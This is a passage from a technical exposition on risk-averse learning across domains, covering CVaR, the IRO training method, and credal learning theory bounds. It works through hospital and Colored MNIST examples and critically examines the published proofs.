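where the sum runs over the domains. The number t acts as a threshold, and only risks above it contribute to the sum. In the earlier example, f has risks 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 in the three hospitals, and g has 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. For f at λ = 0.5, the best threshold is 0.12. Only hospital 3 exceeds it, by 0.28, so the CVaR is 0.12 + 0.28/1.5 = 0.307. Direct averaging gives the same answer, because the worst half of three hospitals consists of hospital 3 and half of hospital 2, and (0.40 + 0.06)/1.5 = 0.307.

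| λ | CVaR of f | CVaR of g | Largest weight on one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.333 |
| 0.13 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.385 |
| 0.33 | 0.260 | 0.230 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.667 |
| 0.67 and above | 0.400 | 0.240 | 1.000 |

At λ = 0 the CVaR is the average risk, and f is better. The two models tie at λ = 2/15, or about 0.13, and g is better at every higher λ. With three hospitals, the CVaR equals the worst-case risk for any λ of two thirds or more.

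The last column of the table comes from a second formula for CVaR, which Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, state in a general form:

CVaR_λ(f) = max of w₁R₁(f) + … + w_dR_d(f), where the weights sum to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(d(1 − λ)).

Each λ therefore has its own credal set, the mixtures of training domains in which no domain has more than the permitted weight, and CVaR is the upper expectation of the loss over that set. At λ = 0 the set contains only the equal mixture, and from λ = 2/3 it is the whole convex hull of the three hospitals. Models f and g tie when the permitted weight is 0.385, the same weight on hospital 3 as in the earlier comparison under mixtures, because hospital 3 is the worst for both models.

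The definition of CVaR in Singh and colleagues' paper differs from the standard one, probably because of a misprint. It combines the λ-quantile of the risks with the mean of the risks at or above that quantile, whereas the standard definition uses only the risks strictly above it. With "at or above", f would have a CVaR of 0.213 at λ = 0.5 instead of 0.307, and at λ = 0 its CVaR would be 0.171, which is lower than its average risk. Muandet's talk uses the strict inequality.

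Singh and colleagues considered letting the operator choose the weights w₁, …, w_d freely, which would cover the whole convex hull. They rejected this because operators would find a list of weights hard to interpret and might put most of the weight on easy domains, which is risk-seeking. CVaR replaces the list with one number and never gives an easier domain more weight than a harder one.

Because of this simplification, a user cannot use λ to express knowledge about which domain the new hospital resembles. Suppose a model k has risks (0.30, 0.05, 0.30). A doctor whose patients are like those of hospital 2 should choose k over f and g, and she could do so if she were free to set the domain weights herself. But at every λ, either f or g has a lower CVaR than k.

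Like the plain average, CVaR depends on how the engineer divides the data into domains. If the two departments of hospital 3 count as separate domains, g has the lower CVaR at every λ, so the switch at 0.13 disappears.

### One model for every level of caution

An augmented hypothesis h(x, λ) maps an input and a level of caution to a prediction, so fixing λ gives an ordinary model. One simple augmented hypothesis uses f for λ below 2/15 and g for λ above it.

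Neural networks can take λ as an input in several ways. Singh and colleagues use a hypernetwork, which is a small network that receives λ and outputs the weights of the main network. For main networks with several layers, they use feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). If z is the output of a hidden unit, a FiLM layer replaces it with

s(λ) × z + b(λ),

where the scale s and the shift b are learned functions of λ. On coloured digits, for instance, a network could learn a scale near 1 for a colour-sensitive unit at low λ and a scale near 0 at high λ, which would switch the unit off for cautious operators.

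Sharing one network across levels may also reduce the data needed. At high λ, CVaR gives no weight to the domains where the model does well, so a separate model for cautious operators would learn from only a few hospitals. An augmented hypothesis changes smoothly with λ, so Singh and colleagues suggest that it can "borrow" information from neighbouring levels.

The idea of giving a network its training objective as an input predates IRO. Brault and colleagues proposed infinite task learning in 2019, and Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed loss-conditional training in 2020, to avoid training many nearly identical networks, such as image compressors with different compression rates. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) describes the procedure. For each mini-batch, the training algorithm draws a λ from a fixed distribution, feeds it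 to the network through FiLM layers, and scores the predictions with the loss function for that λ. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) uses this method to train one classifier for a range of trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms. IRO uses the same kind of network but chooses the distribution of λ differently.

### Comparing models at every λ

Singh and colleagues rank augmented hypotheses by extending Pareto optimality from a finite list of objectives to a continuum. An augmented hypothesis provides a predictor for each λ, and its CVaR at λ is the CVaR of that predictor. One augmented hypothesis dominates another if its CVaR is no higher at any λ and is lower at some λ. A hypothesis that no other dominates is C-Pareto optimal, where C stands for "continuous".

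The hypothesis that switches from f to g at 2/15 dominates both "always f" and "always g". If the network's output could not depend on λ, only "always f" and "always g" would be available, and neither dominates the other. Domination therefore identifies a single best answer only when the network is flexible enough. By Singh and colleagues' Proposition 3.6, if the class contains a hypothesis that is optimal at every λ, then the C-Pareto optimal hypotheses are exactly those that are optimal at every λ.

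Training needs a single number to minimise. One option is to choose a distribution Q over λ and minimise the average

J_Q(h) = E[CVaR_λ(h(·, λ))], where λ follows Q.

According to Proposition 3.7, a hypothesis that minimises J_Q is optimal at every λ to which Q gives positive density, again provided that the class contains one that is optimal everywhere. The reason is that no hypothesis can do better than the optimum at any λ, so one that matches the optimal average cannot do worse anywhere. (Strictly, the proof allows exceptions on a set of λ with probability zero, unless everything varies continuously with λ.)

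This result weakens the case for choosing Q adaptively. Under the conditions of Proposition 3.7, if the network is flexible enough and training succeeds, a uniform Q leads to the same solution as any other distribution that covers all values of λ. Singh and colleagues object even to a uniform Q, as they do to equal domain weights, because it expresses a definite belief, but here that belief does not affect the solution. The choice of Q matters when the network has limited capacity or when training stops before reaching the optimum.

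A small regression problem shows the effect of limited capacity. Suppose all patients in hospitals 1 and 2 stay for two days and all patients in hospital 3 stay for five. A model predicts the same number of days c for everyone, and the loss is the squared error, so the risks are (c − 2)², (c − 2)² and (c − 5)². The average risk is lowest at c = 3 and the worst-case risk at c = 3.5. The best prediction is 2 + 1/(1 − λ) for λ between 0 and 1/3, rising from 3 to 3.5, and remains 3.5 for all higher λ. A network that can represent this curve will learn it under any Q that covers all levels. A model that must use one value of c for every λ cannot be optimal at all of them, so the value it learns depends on Q. It learns c = 3 if Q puts all its weight on λ = 0, and c = 3.5 if Q puts all its weight on λ ≥ 1/3.

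### The shortest combined gradient

Singh and colleagues want training steps that favour no level of caution over another. They argue that a step that improves the model at λ = 0.9 but makes it worse at λ = 0.1 imposes a preference that the learner has no basis for. They therefore want each step to be a C-Pareto improvement, which makes the model better at some λ and worse at none. IRO looks for such steps by choosing a new distribution Q before each step.

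The gradient of an objective is the list of its slopes with respect to the network's weights, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces the objective. Each λ has its own gradient v_λ, and these can conflict. Averaging them under Q gives a combined gradient v. IRO chooses the Q that makes v as short as possible, then steps in the direction −v. Muandet compares this to the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which does the same for a finite list of objectives.

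The shortest combination has a useful geometric property. Its inner product with every individual gradient is at least the square of its own length:

v · v_λ ≥ |v|² for every λ.

If some v_λ had an inner product with v smaller than |v|², moving a little of Q's weight to that λ would produce a combination shorter than v, which is impossible because v is the shortest. A small step of size η changes the objective at λ by approximately −η(v · v_λ), which is at most −η|v|². So if v is not zero, every objective falls. This is Singh and colleagues' Theorem 4.1.

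To illustrate the theorem, suppose the prediction in the regression problem is c(λ) = a + bλ, starting at a = 3.2 and b = 0, and λ is either 0, for the average risk, or 1, for the worst case. At the starting point, the average risk has slope 0.4 in a and 0 in b, because b has no effect when λ = 0. The worst-case risk has slope −3.6 in both a and b.

With equal weights, the combined gradient is (−1.6, −1.8). A step against it raises a, which makes the model worse at λ = 0. The shortest combination, (0.179, −0.199), gives about 94.5 per cent of the weight to λ = 0 and 5.5 per cent to λ = 1. A step of size 0.1 against it lowers the average risk from 2.040 to 2.033 and the worst-case risk from 3.240 to 3.233.

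Both objectives improve slightly, but the same example shows how this rule can fail. With small steps, the average and worst-case risks fall by equal amounts. The average risk can fall by only 0.04, because its minimum is 2, and when it reaches that minimum the worst-case risk is still about 3.20. The gradient at λ = 0 is then zero, so the shortest combination is also zero and training stops. Yet a = 3 and b = 0.5 would give the same average risk with a worst-case risk of 2.25, and training with equal weights would find that solution.

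If we include all λ between 0 and 1, the exact rule does not move from the starting point. A prediction of 3.2 is already optimal for λ = 1/6, so concentrating Q near that value makes the combined gradient arbitrarily small. The same is true of any network that ignores λ and is optimal for one value of it. Such a network meets the condition that Singh and colleagues call C-Pareto stationarity and describe as necessary for optimality, but the example shows that this condition is not sufficient.

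The theorem has two further limits. First, it assumes that each objective is smooth, but CVaR has kinks wherever two domains have equal risk, and worst-case solutions often lie at such points. In the regression problem, for example, all three risks equal 2.25 at c = 3.5. Second, a step size small enough for one λ may be too large for another, so a step size can be safe for the whole continuum only if the objectives are uniformly smooth in λ.

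### One training iteration

In practice, IRO only approximates the shortest combination. Singh and colleagues restrict Q to Beta distributions, a family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. Both parameters start at 1, which gives the uniform distribution. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Draw m random numbers between 0 and 1 and use the current Beta distribution to convert them into values of λ.
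2. For each of these values, run the network with that λ on data from every training domain and compute the risk profile. Each λ needs its own profile because the network's predictions depend on λ.
3. Compute the CVaR at that λ from the profile, along with its gradient with respect to the network's weights.
4. Average the m gradients, and adjust the two Beta parameters so that the average becomes shorter.
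5. Draw new values of λ from the adjusted distribution, average their gradients, and change the network's weights by a small step in the opposite direction.

The engineer repeats this until the combined gradient is close to zero. (The printed algorithm has this stopping condition the wrong way round.)

Suppose that early in training the network's output does not yet depend on λ and has the risk profile of f, and that the first step produces λ = 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9. At λ = 0.05, CVaR weights the three hospitals by 0.298, 0.351 and 0.351. At λ = 0.4 the weights are 0, 0.444 and 0.556, and at λ = 0.9 all the weight is on hospital 3. Hospital 3's average weight is therefore 0.64. If its gradient is large and conflicts with the others, step 4 will move the Beta distribution towards lower values of λ, so the next update will depend less on hospital 3.

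Theorem 4.1 does not fully cover the algorithm, because the algorithm is restricted to Beta distributions. The proof relies on moving a little weight to any single λ, and doing this to a Beta distribution usually produces one that is no longer Beta. A Beta distribution can concentrate near one value or near both ends of the interval, but it cannot concentrate near 0.3 and 0.7 at once. If the shortest combination needs weight in both places, IRO will not find it, and its step may make the model worse at some levels. The approximation may also help, because a Beta distribution that changes gradually from the uniform one need not collapse onto a single λ as the exact rule does. Singh and colleagues report that IRO learned predictors that differ usefully across λ in their experiments, so it evidently does not always stall, though Theorem 4.1 does not explain why.

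The computation needed to find Q grows in proportion to m, but the sampling error in the combined gradient shrinks only with the square root of m, so halving the error takes four times as many values of λ. Singh and colleagues suggest that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly, would be more efficient.

### What the error bound covers

Singh and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 bounds the loss to an operator whose λ was unknown during training. Suppose there are n examples from each domain, the loss never exceeds M, and the engineer draws λ₁, …, λ_m from Q and finds the augmented hypothesis with the lowest average empirical objective over these values. For an operator with level λ_op, the proposition states that the gap between this hypothesis and the best possible one at λ_op is at most

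2M × [√(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2m(1 − q)(1 − q^m)))]

with probability 1 − δ. Here L is a logarithmic term that depends on δ, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that is closer to 1 if Q puts little weight near λ_op. The probability of failure δ must exceed q^m. If q is 0.99, then 100 values of λ allow a confidence of at most 63 per cent, while 500 allow more than 99 per cent. The first square root reflects the limited number of patients and the second the limited number of sampled λ.

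The first of several problems with the proof is that the proposition assumes a linear rule for combining domain risks, so that the value for a sum of two risk profiles is the sum of their values. CVaR is not linear. For two domains and λ = 1/2, the risk profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a CVaR of 1, but their sum, (1, 1), also has a CVaR of 1 rather than 2. The proof uses linearity to show that the empirical objective is correct on average, but with CVaR this objective tends to be too high. If two hospitals both have a true error rate of 0.10 and the engineer tests 100 patients in each, the larger of the two estimates is about 0.117 on average. This problem is fairly easy to repair, because an error in CVaR can never exceed the largest error in any one domain's risk. A bound that controls all d domains at once would need only an extra term of order log d inside the square root.

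A more serious gap is that the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality to bound the difference between empirical and true risk for the model on which that difference is largest. The inequality covers only a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. The engineer chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound needs a term for the richness of the hypothesis class. The ordinary ERM bound in Muandet's talk has such a term, the logarithm of the number of models. Without one, 10,000 examples per domain would make the bound's first term about 0.03 (with M = 1 and L = 4.6) for any class, even one containing a model that memorises the training X-rays and guesses on all others.

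The argument about λ has a similar flaw. It assumes that two risks that both depend on λ have a joint density over a two-dimensional region. But λ is a single number, so the pair can only trace a curve. The proposition also places no limit on how abruptly the augmented hypothesis may change with λ. A hypothesis that predicts perfectly at the m sampled values of λ and guesses at all others would minimise the training objective. The operator's λ would almost certainly not be one of those m values, so the operator would get guesses, however large n and m were.

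A sound version would have to assume some smoothness in λ. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove such a result in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. If a model is within ε of the best achievable CVaR at each level on a grid with spacing h, then it is within ε + 2Lh at every level in between, where L is now a constant that reflects how quickly performance can change with the level. With L = 0.2 and a spacing of 0.05, the extra error is at most 0.02. Their range of levels excludes the exact worst case.

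Even if repaired, Proposition 4.2 would concern the true risks in the training domains and would give no guarantee for a new hospital outside their convex hull. On Colored MNIST, with its original two training domains, the colour rule has a CVaR between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on λ, and the shape rule's is always 0.25, so the operator would not choose the shape rule at any level of caution. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR cannot recover the stable rule unless the training data include at least one domain from the minority group. They propose adding a penalty of λ times the variance of the domain risks, as in V-REx. The variance of the colour rule's error rates is 0.0025, so the coefficient would have to exceed 20 to change the choice at λ = 1, but λ is at most 1. The variant did well in their experiments, so presumably they scaled the penalty differently or some other feature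 of training helped.

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) combines CVaR with anchor regression, which does account for domains outside the training set. Anchor regression protects a linear model against shifts in the same directions as those in the training data, up to a strength set by a parameter γ. In one of the paper's examples, nine tenths of the data have a small shift in one direction and one tenth have a shift three times as large in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shift, because averaging over all the data makes that shift look weak. If training concentrates on the worst tenth of the data, γ = 1 is enough.

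### Later work on adjustable caution

Like IRO, several papers from 2025 and 2026 aim to keep the level of caution adjustable, but they do so for individual outcomes or other kinds of uncertainty. Singh and colleagues had already described applying their framework to a single domain by treating each training example as its own domain, so that CVaR concerns the patients with the largest losses.

Liu and colleagues do something similar for language models. Their model takes a prompt and a level α, which corresponds to 1 − λ, and learns to improve the average score of the worst α fraction of its possible responses to that prompt. A user can choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. During training, the algorithm draws α from a fixed distribution, as in loss-conditional training, and a second network learns the threshold t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A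 small gating network converts α into a mixture of several sets of adjustments to the model's weights. They found this more reliable than stating the level in the prompt. The single model came close to models trained separately for individual levels, and it also worked at levels not used in training but within the training range. They did not use IRO's adaptive search for Q, so their results fit the conclusion from Proposition 3.7 that a fixed distribution can be enough for a flexible model.

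In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) train a network with two outputs instead of a continuum of predictors. They address uncertainty about labels, where disagreement between annotators leaves a set of plausible label distributions for each image. They note that one could train a predictor for every distribution in the set, as in infinite task learning and IRO (which Chau also worked on), but that approximating this through sampled tasks can require a lot of computation. One of their network's outputs minimises the worst-case loss over the set and the other minimises the best-case loss. The final prediction includes every mixture of the two.

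Löhr and colleagues introduce risk aversion after the model has made its prediction. Their model outputs a credal set of class probabilities, and a decision rule then turns the set into one cautious distribution. Caution changes the best prediction even when the probabilities are known exactly. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is logarithmic and only losses above 0.5 count, the best forecast is about 0.61 and 0.39. The less likely class gets extra probability because the loss would be largest if it occurred. The credal set adds protection against errors in the 0.8 and 0.2.

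Robots may need to adjust their caution while they move. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes earlier systems that set the CVaR level from a signal such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and argues that such signals can miss hidden dangers. It instead evaluates each action against a set of possible risk preferences, so the robot needs no explicit rule that converts a sensor reading into one λ.

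In IRO, the learner trains first and the operator states a preference afterwards. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reverse this order in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. Decision-makers first tell a forecaster how they will combine a set of forecasts, for example by averaging or by a min-max rule, and the forecaster then reports a set of beliefs. Earlier results had shown that no deterministic scoring rule could reward honest reports of such sets. Singh, Chau and Muandet show that a scoring rule can do so if it chooses the method of combination at random.

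## Error bounds that hold across a credal set

The error bound for IRO covers only the risks in the training domains. Caprio and colleagues introduced credal learning theory to obtain bounds that hold for every distribution in a credal set. They restate three standard theorems about empirical risk minimisation, replacing the single distribution with a credal set. All their results use zero-one loss, so every risk below is an error rate.

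The engineer first uses records from several hospitals to build a credal set, and assumes that it contains the distribution P of a new hospital. She then collects n labelled records from the new hospital and picks the model f̂ that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Caprio and colleagues call these new records the test set, but in their main theorems she trains the model on them and uses the older records only to build the credal set. In domain generalisation she has no records from the new hospital, so the main theorems do not apply directly and she needs the corollaries, which extend the guarantee from P to any other distribution Q in the set by adding a term to the error bound.

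### A finite class with a perfect model

Suppose the hypothesis class contains |H| models and one of them makes no mistakes under P, a condition known as realisability. The classical theorem, which Caprio and colleagues take from Percy Liang's lecture notes, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f̂, P) ≤ [log|H| + log(1/δ)] / n.

The perfect model makes no mistakes on the n records, so f̂, which makes the fewest, makes none either. A model is bad if its true error rate exceeds ε. The probability that a given bad model makes no mistakes on the n records is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). The probability that at least one bad model makes no mistakes is therefore at most |B| × exp(−εn), where |B| is the number of bad models. The classical theorem replaces |B| with |H| because nobody knows which models are bad.

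With 1,000 models, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is (6.91 + 3.00)/1,000, or about 0.0099. A model with an error rate above this bound has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of making no errors on the 1,000 records, so the chance that any of the 1,000 models has such an error rate and still makes no errors is at most 5 per cent.

Caprio and colleagues keep |B| in the formula. Because P is unknown, they count every model that is bad under at least one member of the credal set. The earlier argument about corners shows that they only need to check the extreme points. The bound depends on the logarithm of this count, so the gain is small. If 900 of the 1,000 models are bad, the bound falls from 0.00990 to 0.00980, about 1 per cent. To halve the bound, all but seven of the models would have to be good under every member of the set. A wider credal set reduces the gain further because more models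 are bad under at least one member.

The paper's main text loosely describes bad models as those with an error rate above zero. In the appendix the threshold is ε, which is also the number the formula is supposed to produce, so the engineer has to solve for ε and |B| together. This is possible because |B| × exp(−εn) falls as ε rises. But as n grows, ε shrinks and more models count as bad. The new bound and the classical one both fall in proportion to 1/n and differ only in a constant, although Caprio and colleagues claim a faster rate. To count the bad models, the engineer also needs each model's error rate under every extreme point, which he or she can only estimate from the older records.

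In the synthetic experiments, the number of bad classifiers has little effect on the bound. The class contains 100 simple classifiers, and the credal set is the hull of three normal distributions with means −5, 0 and 5. With 10 records, 86 classifiers are bad and the bound is 0.745 instead of 0.760, a gain of 2 per cent. With 100 records, 96 are bad and the gain is about half a per cent. Moving the means to −0.1, 0 and 0.1 raises the gain to 3 per cent at 10 records, but it is again below 1 per cent with 100 or more. The credal set therefore helps most when there are few records, where the bound is useless because it is above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing on a two-class problem.

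### A finite class without a perfect model

Realistic data contain label errors and ambiguous cases, so usually no model is perfect. The classical theorem then bounds the gap between f̂ and f*, the best model in the class for P:

R(f̂, P) − R(f*, P) ≤ √(2[log|H| + log(2/δ)] / n).

For the same 1,000 models and 1,000 records, this is 0.146. It falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

Caprio and colleagues again replace |H| with a count of bad models. Here a model is bad if its error rate on the sample differs by more than ε/2 from its true error rate under some extreme point. Which models are bad depends on the sample, and the proof cannot use a set of models chosen after seeing the sample. Suppose each of 1,000 models independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking much better than it is. The chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. When this happens, usually only one model is bad,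 but using 1 in place of 1,000 would give a chance of 1 in 10,000. The proof therefore supports only the version with |H|, which needs no credal set. Even if the smaller count were valid, having 900 bad models instead of 1,000 would lower the bound by only half a per cent.

The experiment on this theorem does not test the credal part. Caprio and colleagues flip some labels at random and fit the classifier to the three older datasets instead of to data from P. They report that, with 100 records, the chosen classifier's error rate is 0.04 above the best possible. They give the credal bound as 0.076, which is the classical value for a class that contains a perfect model, but their formula gives at least 0.27 even if only one model is bad. For comparison, they give the classical bound as 0.268, apparently using base-10 logarithms, but the theorem requires natural logarithms, which give 0.407.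 The observed gap of 0.04 is below all these figures, so the results do not contradict the theorem.

### Infinitely many models

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so log|H| is infinite and the bound needs another measure of how rich the class is. Caprio and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of n records, multiply each sign by a model's loss on that record, and average the results. The complexity is the expected value of this average for whichever model makes it largest. The classical bound becomes

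R(f̂, P) − R(f*, P) ≤ 4 × complexity + √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.086. A complexity of 0.02 gives a total of 0.166. If, for every assignment of signs to the records, the class contains a model that errs on exactly the records with a plus sign, the complexity is 1/2. The first term is then 2, and the bound is vacuous. This happens with large neural networks that can memorise any labelling of their training data.

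The complexity depends on P, which is unknown, so Caprio and colleagues use the largest complexity over the extreme points of the credal set. They acknowledge that this makes the bound looser than the classical one, but the engineer can compute the maximum from the credal set.

However, checking only the extreme points is not enough, because complexity depends on n records at once and so is not linear in P. The same problem arose with the variance of the loss. Suppose every record in hospital A is the same X-ray, every record in hospital B is a second X-ray, and the class contains a model for each combination of right and wrong answers on the two. With n = 2, the complexity is 0.25 in either hospital but 0.375 in an equal mixture, because the models produce more patterns of right and wrong answers on a sample that contains both X-rays. With d extreme points, the complexity of a mixture can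 exceed the largest of theirs by a factor of up to about √d, if the complexity at each extreme point falls in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem would hold with the largest complexity over the whole credal set, but that would be harder to compute.

### The credal diameter

All three theorems concern the distribution that supplied the training records. In the appendix, however, when proving that the classical bound still holds, Caprio and colleagues write that, with probability 1 − δ, the largest error rate of f̂ over the whole credal set is below that bound. This cannot be right in general. If two hospitals always give opposite labels to the same X-ray, a model that makes no errors at one hospital misclassifies every patient at the other.

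The corollaries allow for this by adding a term for the width of the set. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The credal diameter D is the largest total variation distance between two members of the set. The cases that f̂ gets wrong form an event, and the probability of that event is the model's error rate. The error rate under Q therefore exceeds the error rate under P by at most D:

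R(f̂, Q) ≤ R(f̂, P) + D.

The table below gives the bounds for 1,000 records, δ = 0.05 and a diameter of 0.4. The bounds in the last two rows limit how far the error rate of f̂ can exceed the lowest error rate in the class under P.

| Hypothesis class | Bound under P | Bound under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models, one perfect | 0.0099 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 models, none perfect | 0.146 | 0.55 |
| Infinitely many, complexity 0.02 | 0.166 | 0.57 |

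In the first row, the diameter accounts for 98 per cent of the bound under Q. A million records from P would reduce that bound only from 0.410 to 0.400. If two hospitals' distributions do not overlap, D is 1 and the bound rules out no error rate. This can happen even if pneumonia looks the same in every hospital. For example, if every scanner prints the hospital's name on its images, no image could have come from two hospitals. In Caprio and colleagues' first experiment, the normal distributions with means −5 and 5 hardly overlap, so the corollary gives no useful bound there. With means of −0.1 and 0.1, the diameter is about 0.08, still five times the estimation term at 500 records.

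The diameter can also exactly match the increase in error, as it does for the colour rule in Colored MNIST. The domains in this dataset differ only in how often the colour matches the label, so the distance between two domains is the difference between those rates. It is 0.1 between the training domains and 0.8 between the second training domain and the test domain. From that training domain to the test domain, the colour rule's error rate rises by the full 0.8, from 0.10 to 0.90. The shape rule's error rate stays at 0.25, but the bound adds 0.8 to it as well. A bound that depends on the model only through its error under P therefore gives no reason to prefer the shape rule.

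When no model is perfect, the corollaries compare f̂ under Q with the best model under P. A hospital would rather know how much worse f̂ is than the best model for its own patients. Bounding that gap requires adding the diameter twice, because the lowest possible error rate can be as much as D lower under Q than under P. For the second row of the table, this gives 0.146 + 0.8 = 0.946, which is almost uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

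Caprio and colleagues also cover a new sample whose distribution changes after the first k records. They fit one model to each part and bound the sum of the two error rates by [log|B| + log(1/δ)] × [1/k + 1/(n − k)]. If all 1,000 models count as bad, the bound is 0.040 for a change halfway through 1,000 records and 0.110 for a change after 100. The engineer has to know when the change happened. The proof combines two statements that each hold with probability 0.95, so it supports a confidence of about 0.90 for the sum, not the 0.95 stated in the corollary.

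### Perfect models across a credal set

Cuzzolin, who also worked on credal learning theory, considered what realisability should mean when there is a set of distributions. In *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024), Cuzzolin seeks a bound on a model's largest error rate over the whole credal set, when the training data come from one unknown member. He proposes two versions of the condition:

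- Credal realisability: some member of the set has a perfect model.
- Uniform credal realisability: every member has a perfect model, which may differ from one member to another.

*Reasoning with random sets* (2024), a research agenda for statistics based on set-valued random variables, contains the same two conditions.

Credal realisability is not enough for the classical proof. The training data may come from a member of the credal set that has no perfect model, so f̂ may make mistakes on the sample, and the argument about bad models that make no mistakes on the sample no longer applies. Cuzzolin notes that one could assume the data come from the member that does have a perfect model. Under uniform credal realisability, f̂ makes no mistakes on the sample whichever member supplied it.

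For a finite class, uniform credal realisability means that a single model makes no mistakes under any member of the credal set. Suppose instead that each model makes mistakes under at least one member. A credal set contains the mixtures of its members, so it contains a mixture of all these members. Every model makes mistakes under that mixture, which contradicts the condition.

Even this does not give Cuzzolin's bound, and he presents his theorem only as a sketch. For example, in a version of the coloured digits without label noise, colour could always match the label in the training domain and never match it in another. Classifying by shape would make no errors in either domain, but a learner with data only from the training domain could not distinguish it from classifying by colour.

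Data from the other extreme points would solve the problem. Suppose the credal set is the convex hull of three hospitals' distributions, one of the 1,000 models is perfect in all three hospitals, and the engineer has 1,000 records from each. With probability 0.95, any model that makes no mistakes on the 3,000 records has an error rate of at most [log 1,000 + log(3/0.05)]/1,000 = 0.011 in every hospital, and therefore under every mixture. This bound does not depend on the credal set's diameter, so it holds even if the hospitals' distributions do not overlap.

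### Input shift and labeller disagreement

The diameter of a credal set does not show why its members differ. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) point out that two problems with the same diameter may need different remedies. If a new hospital has different patients or scanners, the engineer should adapt the model to its images. If radiologists disagree about the same images, the hospital needs better labels.

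Their structured credal set is built from a finite list of input distributions, called environments, and a finite list of labellers. An environment might be the X-rays taken at one hospital. A labeller assigns probabilities to the possible labels of any given input. Each pair of an environment and a labeller defines a joint distribution, and the credal set is the convex hull of these distributions. Three hospitals and four radiologists give twelve joint distributions, some of which may describe situations that nobody has observed, such as the patients of hospital 1 with labels from a radiologist who has worked only in hospital 3. The structured set can therefore be larger than the convex hull of the hospitals' actual joint distributions.

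If two pairs share a labeller, the total variation distance between them equals the distance between their input distributions. If they share an environment, it equals the expected disagreement between the labellers, which is the distance between their label probabilities averaged over the inputs. When both differ, Venkatesh and colleagues obtain bounds by changing one ingredient at a time. Define

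- s = the largest distance between two input distributions;
- a = the largest expected disagreement between two labellers in any environment;
- m = the largest disagreement between two labellers on any single input.

Their main theorem then bounds the diameter:

max{s, a} ≤ D ≤ s + min{a, (1 − s)m}.

The factor 1 − s appears because disagreement can add to the distance only where the input distributions overlap. An input that occurs in only one of two environments already identifies that environment.

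Suppose the input shift is 0.4, the expected disagreement is 0.2 and the maximal disagreement is 0.5. The lower bound is 0.4. For the upper bound, (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3 is larger than 0.2, so the smaller figure counts and the diameter is at most 0.6. Both ends of the range are possible. Let 40 per cent of the X-rays in hospital A be of a kind that hospital B never takes, let another 40 per cent in B be of a kind that A never takes, and let the remaining 60 per cent be equally common in both. Two radiologists differ by 0.5 in their probability of reporting pneumonia, but only for some images:

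- If they differ only on the images specific to A, the diameter is 0.4, because the disagreement concerns images that already identify the hospital.
- If they differ only on two thirds of the shared images, which make up 40 per cent of the images in each hospital, the diameter is 0.6.

Venkatesh and colleagues call this interaction the gating effect. In one simulation, they slide a window of inputs across a region where two labellers disagree, holding the input shift at about 0.38. The joint distance rises sharply when the window passes over the disputed region. An engineer who trained a model on an environment with few disputed cases could therefore underestimate the effect of a modest change in the patients.

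Colored MNIST illustrates the limit from overlap if we treat the link from image to label in each domain as a labeller. Colour and shape agree in 70 per cent of images in the second training domain and 30 per cent in the test domain, so the input shift is 0.4. The two domains' labellers differ by 0.71 on every image. The sum of 0.4 and 0.71 exceeds 1, but the overlap limits the labellers' contribution to (1 − 0.4) × 0.71 = 0.43. The theorem therefore puts the diameter between 0.71 and 0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83, and the actual value is 0.80.

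If each labeller always gives the same label to the same input, m is 1 when two of them disagree about even one input. The upper bound is then the smaller of s + a and 1, so overlap only caps the bound at 1, which a distance cannot exceed anyway.

The decomposition does not make the error bound tighter, because the upper limit it gives is never below the diameter. In the example with a perfect model, an engineer who knows only s, a and m has to add 0.6 to the estimation term of 0.0099. But she can use the decomposition to see what would reduce that addition. She would have to add only 0.4 if the radiologists agreed on a common standard, or at most 0.2 if instead the hospitals had identical inputs.

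### Measuring disagreement

When all labellers see the same inputs, the diameter equals the largest expected disagreement, and the engineer can estimate it. For labellers who are consistent, it is the highest rate at which any two of them give different labels. With N labellers and n inputs that all of them have labelled, the estimate is within

√(log[N(N − 1)/δ] / (2n))

of the true diameter with probability 1 − δ. Ten radiologists would need to label about 375 X-rays for a margin of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. Nobody needs to know the correct labels.

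When labellers make random errors, their disagreement can exceed the diameter. Suppose two radiologists independently mislabel a random 10 per cent of images each. They disagree on 18 per cent of images, but their label probabilities are identical, so the diameter is zero. Venkatesh and colleagues state that observed disagreement is in general only an upper bound on the diameter. Yet their formula for noisy annotators sets the diameter equal to the disagreement, which contradicts their earlier result that the distance is the average difference in label probabilities. In this example, the formula would add 0.18 to the error bound, even though the noise is the same whichever radiologist supplies the labels.

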